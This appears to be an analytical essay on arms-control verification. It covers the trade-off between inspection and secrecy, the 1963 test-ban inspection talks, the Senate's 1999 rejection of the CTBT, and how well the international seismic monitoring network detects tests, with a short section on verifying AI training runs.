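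What the parties agree to limit affects both how much inspection they need and how much they will accept. If a state is skilled in nuclear technology, a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when there should be none. Inspectors could check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

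### The evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping Iraqis who hoped to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

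Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes further than their evidence. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years after 1991 and planned to resume its work once sanctions ended. It is also unclear whether a US government that wanted Saddam gone would have been satisfied with his disarmament. The recordings are good evidence for the narrower claim that he had reasons to fear inspectors even when he had no weapons for them to find.

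The interwar treaties are a cleaner test because the same governments dealt with several kinds of weapon at once. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon enough. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let armies expand quickly. Allied supervision of Germany had shown that inspectors could monitor such forces, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it depended on other countries not knowing. If France saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Governments reached agreements on ships but not on aircraft or armies.

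In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed unlimited inspections, though Nitze later acknowledged that it did not want them on its own soil. In the second round, negotiators found a way to monitor a Soviet missile plant with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This preserved most of the ability to detect violations while revealing fewer secrets. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political changes such as a new leader can persuade a state that had expected deception to risk an intensively verified agreement. It is therefore hard to say how much of the success came from the sensor and how much from Gorbachev.

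The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure suggests the trade-off is common, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Coe and Vaynman also reject the view, which they associate with Allan Krass among others, that domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. In their account, domestic politics is difficult because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. But both explanations can be true of the same negotiation, since an official who opposes a treaty can demand access that the other side cannot safely grant. SIPRI's 1985 study gives a possible example in President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each superpower's aircraft photograph the other's territory. American leaders sincerely feared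 a surprise attack, but their own air force lacked accurate targets for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, and the flights would have supplied them. Moscow therefore had good reason to refuse, and many believed that Washington expected it to.

### Silos and fermenters

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies on two variables to find which ones make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much inspection an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would learn.

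| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles from the 1970s: satellites could verify limits | Warships: ordinary intelligence was enough |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: talks failed |

Missiles became easier to limit as they changed. In 1964 an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, largely because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Satellites could count the silos, which were large and fixed, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for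 the change. Vaynman and Volpe instead cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that stressed the visible differences between the two kinds of rocket. Satellites improved and the rockets diverged in the same years, and both changes probably helped.

According to War on the Rocks, a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and satellites cannot show which. An inspector would have to enter the plant and perhaps take samples or read production records, which could expose valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in the "dead zone", where an agreement needs intrusive inspection but inspection would reveal too much for states to allow it. The Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless exists, without inspectors, so the dead zone seems to rule out only verified agreements.

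The classification is less convincing for chemical weapons. It describes chemical and biological weapons in nearly the same terms, as specialised arms whose civilian counterparts are used throughout the economy. Yet it counts chemical technology as having few uses, because its military role is narrow, and biotechnology as having many. A treaty with inspections covers chemical weapons, although companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. Wide civilian use therefore does not rule out inspection by itself, and something else must explain part of the difference between chemical and biological weapons.

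Verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was a real problem, though officials who opposed a ban may have welcomed the problem. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might disclose too much. Critics suspected a pretext, since many of its officials opposed any ban. But the Carter administration had wanted a ban, and in 1977 its officials also judged that verification would be extremely hard. Its talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente.

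### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban faced this trade-off. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the superpowers stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomatic history, reports that the Soviet Union held that instruments outside a country's borders could verify a ban. The Western powers wanted inspectors as well, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. SIPRI's study reports that Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, complained that this was like arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

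Moscow first offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when Washington wanted 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to Time's chronology of the talks. Khrushchev revived it in the winter of 1962–63. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) recalls asking the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, for evidence that distant instruments could identify explosions on their own. Kuznetsov replied that this would only prolong the discussion and rejected any scientific link between the number of unexplained tremors and the number of visits. The offer of three was a political concession, and perhaps partly the result of a misunderstanding. Kuznetsov later claimed that Dean had said the United States would accept three, which Dean denied.

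The United States began with a formula of one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, which meant up to 20. Dean then told Kuznetsov that better instruments would allow eight to ten. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and defended that number by arguing that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons. Dean's formula gives seven only if there were about 35 unidentified events a year. The fall from 20 to seven in a few years came partly from better seismology, but the last reductions look like bargaining.

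If inspectors chose at random among dozens of unexplained events, even seven visits a year would probably have missed a single secret test. Dean's more practical objection to a small quota was that a government would never want to use its last visit, in case something more suspicious happened later in the year. A government allowed three visits might therefore make only one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the host could refuse inspections. The United States wanted obligatory visits, in which an international commission would identify an unexplained event and its team would have a right to go to the site. Khrushchev offered "invitational" visits, and Dean could not tell from the wording whether Moscow could turn the inspectors away. If it could, it might have allowed none of the three visits. Washington also wanted eight to ten seismic stations on Soviet soil with international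 supervisors, while Moscow offered two or three automatic ones. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was therefore too optimistic when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that only the number of inspections remained to be settled (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*).

In April 1963 the Western governments reportedly proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The gap between the two sides had shrunk to little more than one inspection a year, but they still did not agree. On 15 July Khrushchev told Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections at all. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that the two envoys saw no use in arguing and accepted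 a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Those tests could be detected from outside the Soviet Union. Underground tests required inspectors, so the treaty left them out, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. Harriman thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, and a treaty without inspections was enough for that.

### Would a softer demand have saved the deal?

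The record does not settle whether the talks would have produced a treaty if Washington had accepted three inspections a year in February. There is some support for the common account that the two governments lost a comprehensive ban over a difference of four inspections a year. Most Soviet earthquakes happened around Kamchatka, in the Pamirs and in other outlying regions, so four more visits would probably have taught spies little about the Soviet heartland. But that also makes it harder to explain Moscow's refusal by fear of espionage alone. The dispute over obligatory visits suggests that Moscow may never have offered three inspections in the sense Washington meant. Its withdrawal of the three could show that it would accept no inspections in the end, or that months of haggling had turned it against the idea.

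Coe and Vaynman's model supports the complaint about excessive demands only when deterring cheating takes less inspection than the other side can safely accept. A government that then demands eight sites when five would do destroys a workable deal. But if deterrence requires five sites and the other side can safely open only three, a government that settles for three gets an agreement its rival will break. Instead of relaxing its demands, that government needs an inspection method that reveals less, a limit that takes less checking, or an outside inspector whom both sides trust.

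Outsiders often have trouble telling which kind of failure has occurred, because each government keeps its weaknesses secret. The governments themselves may not know either. Coe and Vaynman assume that each side understands what the other has to lose, but by their own evidence Washington did not understand why Saddam resisted. A government may therefore destroy a workable deal by asking for access without realizing how dangerous that access would be to the other side.

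### Better analysis can cut both ways

Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, doubts that better technology can solve this problem for AI by letting states verify more while intruding less. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. The computing centres that run them are easier to find than a suspicious fermenter, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But the same centre may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley therefore places AI between silos and fermenters, whereas Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone.

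Daley worries that the tools used to spot a forbidden training run can also be used to infer other things from the same data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combining these with satellite images and hiring records could reveal much more. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data with future tools, so it hands over less. The rival is then less certain of compliance, and its domestic critics demand more access.

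Whether better tools help or hurt depends on which effect grows faster. In the earlier example, five to seven sites would support a deal. If better analysis doubles both the detection gained from each site and the value of the other information, exactly three sites would work. If the value of the other information triples instead, deterrence still requires three sites but only two are safe, so no deal is possible. But if better analysis of satellite images alone raises the chance of detection above 0.40, the parties need no inspectors. Daley has no measurements showing which outcome is more likely for AI.

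He proposes letting the inspected state check what monitors collect, keep and pass on, so that the monitors learn whether it complied and as little else as possible. He considers it unproven that any system could achieve this against a determined government. Even a working system would not limit what a rival's intelligence services could infer from other sources.

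## The United States Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999

The 1963 treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have ended such tests everywhere. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 155 states had signed by the time Kimball (1999) described its defeat in the Senate in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*. In *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, Dannheisser (1999) noted that the Senate had never before rejected an arms control agreement in the nuclear age.

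Senators who opposed the treaty argued that nobody could verify it, but they also gave other reasons, and some of them would probably have voted no even if monitors could have detected every test. The treaty's defeat is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that demands for near-perfect detection destroy useful agreements.

### The ban and its verification

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no time limit. A nuclear explosion's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, so a one-kiloton test equals 1,000 tons. The Clinton administration read the treaty as banning explosions of any yield, however small, but allowing subcritical experiments, in which scientists use ordinary explosives on nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

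The treaty provided for an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations to detect violations using four technologies, including seismographs. Its planners wanted it to detect explosions of about one kiloton or more if the tester did nothing to hide them. The stations were already under construction in 1999, and the United States was paying about a quarter of the cost.

A party could also ask for an on-site inspection. Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, said in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999) that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council had to approve the request, and that the inspected state could bar inspectors from 50 square kilometres of its territory. He preferred the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

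No inspection could take place until 44 named states had ratified the treaty. During the debate on 8 October, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, counted 26 ratifications, according to the Congressional Record (1999). India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, were among the named states that had not ratified it. American ratification would not have brought inspectors to any test site soon, but the treaty could never enter into force without it.

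### Twelve days in October

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and for two years very little happened. Jesse Helms, who had led the opposition to the INF Treaty, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. He refused to hold hearings until Clinton also submitted changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on global warming. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, to ask for hearings. By late August the press was reporting that the Democrats might block other Senate business to get the hearings.

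Meanwhile Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, lobbied undecided colleagues with the help of James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense. Approving a treaty takes a two-thirds vote, or 67 votes in a full Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Kyl claimed to have had 34 opponents by 14 September, according to Daryl Kimball's longer account in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*.

The treaty's supporters knew nothing of this. On 22 September the White House and the Senate Democrats agreed to propose a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Lott might respond by scheduling a vote at once and thought it unlikely. A week later he did, offering ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. When the Democrats refused, Helms said he was "absolutely astonished", according to the Congressional Record. On 1 October the Democrats accepted 14 hours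 of debate and a vote as early as 12 October, partly because they expected that the treaty would otherwise wait until the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden, a Democrat from Delaware, compared the choice to a murder victim's choice between dying "with no one knowing who shot you" and dying with the world knowing who did it.

The committees held their hearings from 5 to 7 October. Lugar complained that the agreement had reduced a process of many months to a few days and that "many Senators know little about this treaty". Lott replied that recent treaties had usually taken six to twelve hours on the floor, while this one would take 15 or 16. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, counted days rather than hours. According to his figures in the Congressional Record, the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had received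 eight days of hearings and 18 on the floor.

Opponents had a fair answer to the complaint that the Senate had rushed. The treaty had been before the Senate for two years, and one subcommittee had examined it in a hearing that the Senate published as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*. James Inhofe of Oklahoma pointed out that the schedule had required unanimous consent, so any senator could have stopped it.

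By 8 October both sides expected the treaty to fail. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators wrote to the leadership on 12 October in favour of putting off the vote until the next Congress, in 2001. Lott did not want the treaty to return during the 2000 election campaign. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty, told the Senate that Clinton had declined to promise that it would not return then, because he might need to call for ratification if events changed and would have had trouble explaining the promise to allies.

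Changing the schedule also required unanimous consent. Inhofe had announced that he would object, and on the eve of the vote he and four others, including Kyl and Helms, reportedly hurried to Lott's office to say that they would block any deal. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, had argued that postponement would let the White House claim that it had saved the treaty: "There is no conservative victory in that." They also had a legal motive, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify. Opponents placed a column in the Congressional Record warning that a delay would leave the United States under that obligation and unable to resume testing.

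On 13 October the Senate voted on whether to return to the treaty after other business. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a former Democratic majority leader, asked for 15 minutes to speak beforehand, and Lott refused. The motion passed by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The final vote was 48 for the treaty and 51 against, and Byrd answered "present". Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

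Sixty-two senators signed the letter asking for delay, and at least 17 of them must have been Republicans because there were only 45 Democrats. All of those Republicans nevertheless voted the next day to go ahead, which suggests that party discipline decided the timing. Even if all 62 had voted for the treaty, it would have fallen five votes short, so the haste did not necessarily cause its defeat.

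### The case that nobody could verify it

Kyl opened the debate for the opponents on 8 October. According to the Congressional Record, he called the treaty "totally unverifiable" and said that effective verification requires high confidence of detecting militarily significant cheating in good time. This is close to Nitze's formula, but Kyl defined military significance much more broadly. He included "any nuclear test that gives a nation information to maintain its weapons" or to develop better ones. Since even a very small test can provide some information, his definition turned a standard that tolerates small violations into a nearly airtight one.

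Kyl's argument about muffled tests did not depend on that definition. In a technique called decoupling, a state fires a device inside a large underground cavity, such as a hollow in a salt dome, to weaken the seismic signal. Kyl said that this could reduce the signal by up to a factor of 70, so that a 1,000-ton explosion would look like one of 14 tons. American designers had generally been able to prove a new weapon with tests of one to ten kilotons. If the same factor applied to a ten-kiloton test, it would look like an unmuffled explosion of about 143 tons, far below the one kiloton that planners had designed the network to detect. On these figures, a cheater with a good enough cavity could test new weapons much as the United States had done and escape detection by the network.

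A cheater might also avoid blame for a test that everyone detected. Kyl imagined a country towing a device out to sea on a barge and exploding it there, where nobody could show whose it was.

The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. John Holum, the State Department official responsible, had told senators that the United States chose not to seek a definition because agreeing on a technical one would have been extremely difficult and possibly counterproductive. Kyl worried about hydronuclear tests, which can help weapons designers even when they release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. According to Lugar, Russia thought the treaty allowed such tests, while the United States thought it did not. If so, Russia could have carried them out and claimed to be complying. Better sensors would not have settled that dispute, because the two governments could have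 agreed on what happened and still disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it.

Senators cited recent events in Russia to support these worries. Citing the press, Smith said the CIA had admitted it could not verify whether some suspected tests were real. Lugar mentioned incidents at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, which he said had taken place in a granite cave that muffled explosions. Kyl cited one newspaper report that the intelligence agencies could not confidently detect low-yield tests, and another that they believed Russia and China had both tested that year. Both reports could be true if the agencies had noticed suspicious events but could not identify them. But a government that only suspects a test will find it hard to persuade 29 other members of a council to send inspectors.

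James Woolsey, Clinton's first director of central intelligence, had testified that verifying a zero-yield ban from afar was "extraordinarily difficult, to the point of near impossibility". Lugar also asked what would happen if monitors caught a violator. The treaty relied mainly on sanctions, which a state determined to have nuclear weapons might accept. The treaty's council could refer a grave case to the United Nations, but any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a response. Lugar had "little confidence that the verification and enforcement provisions will dissuade other nations" from testing. His point about enforcement does not depend on an airtight standard of verification, since even certain detection fails to deter a state that expects to go unpunished.

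Lugar's objections carried weight because he had a record of supporting arms control. He had managed the Senate's consideration of many agreements and fought for the INF Treaty, two treaties reducing strategic weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When he announced his opposition on 7 October, the test ban treaty's already slim chances fell further, according to International Information Programs, a US government news service.

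### What a small secret test would gain

Supporters conceded that some tests might escape detection. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, told the Senate that monitors might miss very small tests and larger decoupled ones, and that a state could explode a device at sea without revealing that it was responsible. He still thought the country would be "much, much, much better off" with the treaty than without it (Congressional Record, 12 October 1999).

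The argument for tolerating these gaps was that a cheater would gain little from a small test. Kimball wrote that a state could not adequately assess a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the powerful kind that missiles carry, through tests with yields below a few hundred tons. The JASON group, which advises the US government on science, had concluded in 1995 that the very smallest tests would contribute little to a new type of weapon. Kimball considered verification effective if a potential violator believed that the risk of getting caught outweighed the benefit. This deterrence condition allows a low chance of detection where the gain is also low.

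This answers Kyl well on hydronuclear tests but less well on decoupling, because a muffled test of several kilotons is not a small test. Supporters therefore had to show that states could not easily muffle large explosions, or could not do so in secret. In the *New York Times* on 8 October, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany simply assured the Senate that "we need have no fear of the risk of cheating." Kimball claimed that international, national and civilian instruments together could monitor tests of one ton or less, a thousand times lower than Kyl's threshold, but gave no source for the figure. Lugar thought the United States could detect nothing "below a few kilotons". Senators had little chance of resolving such a wide difference in 14 hours.

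Kyl's case also had weaknesses. He called hiding a test "a very simple task" for Russia or China, but a few sentences later acknowledged that evasive techniques were "expensive and complex", though cheap compared with a whole weapons programme. He also argued that North Korea, Iran and Iraq could build a basic bomb without testing. If that was right, missing one of their tests would make little difference to whether they had a bomb. The main danger from secret testing would be advanced designs, especially from Russia and China, which already had large arsenals or experienced designers.

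On 8 October, Specter agreed that no monitoring system was perfect and said the Senate had to decide whether the country would be "better off with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty or without it". Biden had just asked nearly the same question. Specter argued that a halt to testing would help preserve the United States' enormous lead in nuclear weapons. He thought the risks of imperfect verification were minimal compared with those of further tests by India and Pakistan and of an arms race that other countries might copy.

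Specter's question accounts for a danger that Kyl's standard leaves out. Without the treaty, Russia, China and India could test openly and as often as they liked. But a senator who believed that American weapons would decay without testing, while rivals secretly maintained theirs, could accept Specter's question and still prefer no treaty.

### The American arsenal and permanent limits

Many opponents worried more about American warheads than about foreign tests. Kyl began his speech with a letter from six former secretaries of defense, who said senators should focus on "one dominant, inescapable result", which was declining confidence in the country's own weapons. He turned to verification only after discussing the arsenal and the spread of nuclear weapons. Lugar also discussed the arsenal first, and Smith called it "my most serious concern".

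The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relied instead on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which inspects and repairs old warheads and uses computer simulations and laboratory experiments to predict how they would perform. The program's full set of tools would not be ready until about 2010. Kyl quoted a 1987 study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which found that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to correct problems after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem.

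Kimball responded with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, while inspectors had found most of them by taking warheads apart. Only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had revealed a flaw caused by ageing. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because Livermore counted designs while the later study counted individual defects, and one serious error can affect every warhead of a type. The laboratory directors told the Senate that they could not guarantee the arsenal indefinitely without tests, but wrote the next day that they were confident of maintaining it if the program received full support.

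Opponents demanded certainty that weapons would stay reliable without testing at least as firmly as they demanded it on verification. Lugar said that before relying on a substitute for testing "we must have complete faith in its efficacy". Inhofe quoted Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, on the uncertainty of going without tests and added, "I don't want to live with uncertainty." Biden, who favored the treaty, listed Robinson among its supporters. Kimball thought deterrence did not require an absolute guarantee, since the president could withdraw from the treaty if a critical weapon became unreliable.

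Some senators doubted that withdrawal would be a real option. John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, warned that announcing doubts about American weapons would alarm allies who depended on them. Specter replied that resuming tests without a treaty would send the same signal. Smith objected that the United States might withdraw too late to catch up.

A distrust of permanent limits underlay the opposition. Smith said that no president before Clinton had proposed a test ban with both "zero yield and unlimited duration". General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Warner that the country should keep developing new weapons and remain free to test them. His letter did not mention verification, so better monitoring would not have met his objection. Kyl also doubted arms control in general, and reminded colleagues that the Catholic Church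 had tried to ban the crossbow in 1139.

### Kimball's account and Kyl's

Lott said after the vote that it had been about the treaty's substance, and Kyl made the same claim ten years later. *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009) disputed it, blaming the defeat on political miscalculations by the treaty's supporters, deep partisan divisions and many senators' failure to understand the main issues. Kimball's earlier account also faulted Clinton for not running a sustained campaign. The White House had been busy with NATO expansion, an impeachment trial and a war in the Balkans, and it never appointed anyone to coordinate support for the treaty.

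Both men had an interest in their own explanation of the defeat. Kimball directed a coalition that had campaigned for the treaty, and another Senate might approve it if it had lost through blunders and bad luck. Kyl maintained that it had lost on its merits, which would mean there was no reason to bring it back.

Good evidence supports Kimball's account of the politics. Lugar, who opposed the treaty, agreed that presidential leadership had been "almost entirely absent". The parties were too sharply divided for technical judgment alone to explain it, since members of both could hear the same witnesses and attend the same classified briefing. Specter recalled Warner telling him that the record was adequate for a vote either for or against the treaty, depending on how one looked at the evidence. The day after the vote, in *The President's News Conference* (1999), Clinton called it "partisan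 politics of the worst kind".

Hostility to Clinton does not fully explain the vote. Lugar and Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, both opposed the test ban after supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same president. If Kyl really had 34 votes by 14 September, the short schedule did not create the blocking minority. It may only have deprived supporters of a chance to break it up. Kimball himself wrote that nobody will ever know whether stronger presidential leadership and a better case for the treaty could have won this Senate's approval. Some Republicans still wanted more time in October. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska wanted more hearings and said he would vote no if Lott held the vote that week. John McCain of Arizona also preferred a delay, but he voted against the treaty when the vote went ahead.

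### Would perfect detection have saved the treaty?

The treaty fell 19 votes short. The demand for airtight verification defeated it single-handedly only if about 19 more senators would have voted yes had monitors been able to detect every test. Nobody polled senators about this, but their stated objections give some indication.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would perfect detection have met it? |
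|---|---|---|
| Small or muffled tests could go unseen | Kyl, Lugar, Smith | Yes |
| The treaty did not define a nuclear explosion | Kyl, Lugar | No, though it would have settled the facts |
| Violators would escape punishment | Lugar | No |
| American warheads would become less reliable | Kyl, Lugar, Smith, Inhofe | Mostly no |
| The limits were permanent and ruled out new weapons | Smith, Vessey | No |
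| The Senate had too little time | Hagel, Lugar | No |

Concerns about detection and warhead reliability were partly connected. Smith argued that the United States could not see what its rivals were doing, and "if our stockpile is not reliable because we don't test, they gain on us." If monitors could have proved that Russia and China were not testing either, every arsenal would have aged under the same restriction, and Smith might have worried less about losing ground. But perfect detection would not have reassured a senator who wanted certainty that American warheads would work, regardless of the condition of Russia's.

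Kyl seems to have considered either problem enough to reject the treaty. He said that it would be irresponsible to ratify an unverifiable agreement, "especially when that treaty will inevitably reduce our confidence in our own nuclear deterrent". Lugar also gave both reasons, and he objected to the treaty's weak enforcement. Verification may have been decisive for some of the 51 senators who voted no, but neither of the two leading critics relied on it alone. The vote is therefore good evidence that opponents used a nearly airtight standard against the treaty, but weak evidence that this standard defeated it.

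After the vote, most Republican opponents of the treaty still wanted the United States to continue its own testing moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). The moratorium gave the United States no right to inspect other countries, and it did not stop American warheads from ageing. Unlike the treaty, it left the United States free to resume testing whenever it chose.

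## What test-ban monitoring has detected since 1999

In October 1999, senators were predicting how a network that hardly existed would perform. Lugar thought the United States could detect nothing below a few kilotons, while Kimball put the limit at one ton. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the International Monitoring System had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 by February 2011. In February 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Governments kept building the network although the treaty never entered into force, so the predictions can now be compared with its record.

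### How the stations tell an explosion from an earthquake

A state testing in secret would probably do so underground, where seismographs are the most useful instruments. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock and produces strong compressional waves, which arrive first. An earthquake produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways, and stronger surface waves. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), surface waves from a shallow earthquake are typically six to eight times larger than those from an explosion whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. Depth also helps distinguish the two, since an event more than 10 kilometres down is almost certainly not a bomb.

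Below about magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too weak to measure from far away, so analysts compare the high-frequency compressional and shear waves recorded at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. Because the Earth's crust affects these waves differently from place to place, analysts need earlier events from the same region for comparison. Near Lop Nor, China's former test site, they have records of both earthquakes and nuclear tests. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event there looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

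Seismographs cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, so the network's design includes 80 radionuclide stations that filter the air for radioactive particles. Half of them are also designed to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep up through cracks for weeks because it does not react with rock. The proportions of its isotopes help to distinguish a bomb from a reactor, and analysts use weather models to trace the air back towards its source.

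Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans and can detect explosions there of a few kilograms from thousands of kilometres away. Infrasound stations record the very low-frequency sound of explosions in the air. They would probably detect the test on a barge that Kyl imagined, but the Academy's 2002 panel agreed with him that it might be hard to prove which country was responsible.

### How small an explosion the network can detect

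The National Research Council's committee gave the detection threshold for Asia as magnitude 3.4, meaning that an event of that size has a 90 per cent chance of being detected by at least three stations, enough to estimate its location. Smaller events can still be detected, but the chance falls gradually as magnitude decreases.

To convert magnitude into yield, the committee used a formula for small explosions in hard rock: magnitude = 4.45 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. This applies where rock carries seismic waves well, as in North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China. In Iran and much of Turkey the waves weaken faster, and 4.05 replaces 4.45. The results, for the 38 primary seismic stations sending data in late 2007, were:

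| Area | Magnitude detected with 90% probability | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where waves weaken faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |

The 2002 panel included three former directors of US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. It had calculated that the finished network would detect explosions of 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. The 2012 committee expected that adding the missing stations would lower the threshold in Asia by another 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units, which would bring it to between 55 and 70 tons where seismic waves travel well. The 2002 calculation was therefore about right or slightly optimistic.

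By other measures, the network is less sensitive. The CTBTO claims to identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, which is close to the committee's figure for the worst-placed regions. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) estimated from more than 5,000 events that the network's reviewed bulletin for the region around Lop Nor is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. By the committee's formula, that is roughly 350 tons, about four times the committee's figure for Asia. Part of the gap arises because stations often record small events that never reach the bulletin.

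By any of these figures, Lugar was too pessimistic about detecting tests that nobody tries to hide. Kimball's figure of one ton was too low for most of the world, even with national sensors added. The committee's public figure for regional monitoring of the countries that most concern the United States was about 20 tons. Former test sites may be an exception, because analysts can search for signals that match recordings of old explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites two Livermore experts who thought this might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less.

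Greater sensitivity also brings more possible false alarms. About 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3. On the last day of 1992, an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Russia's Arctic test site, and seismologists took several months to identify it as a very small earthquake.

### North Korea's six tests

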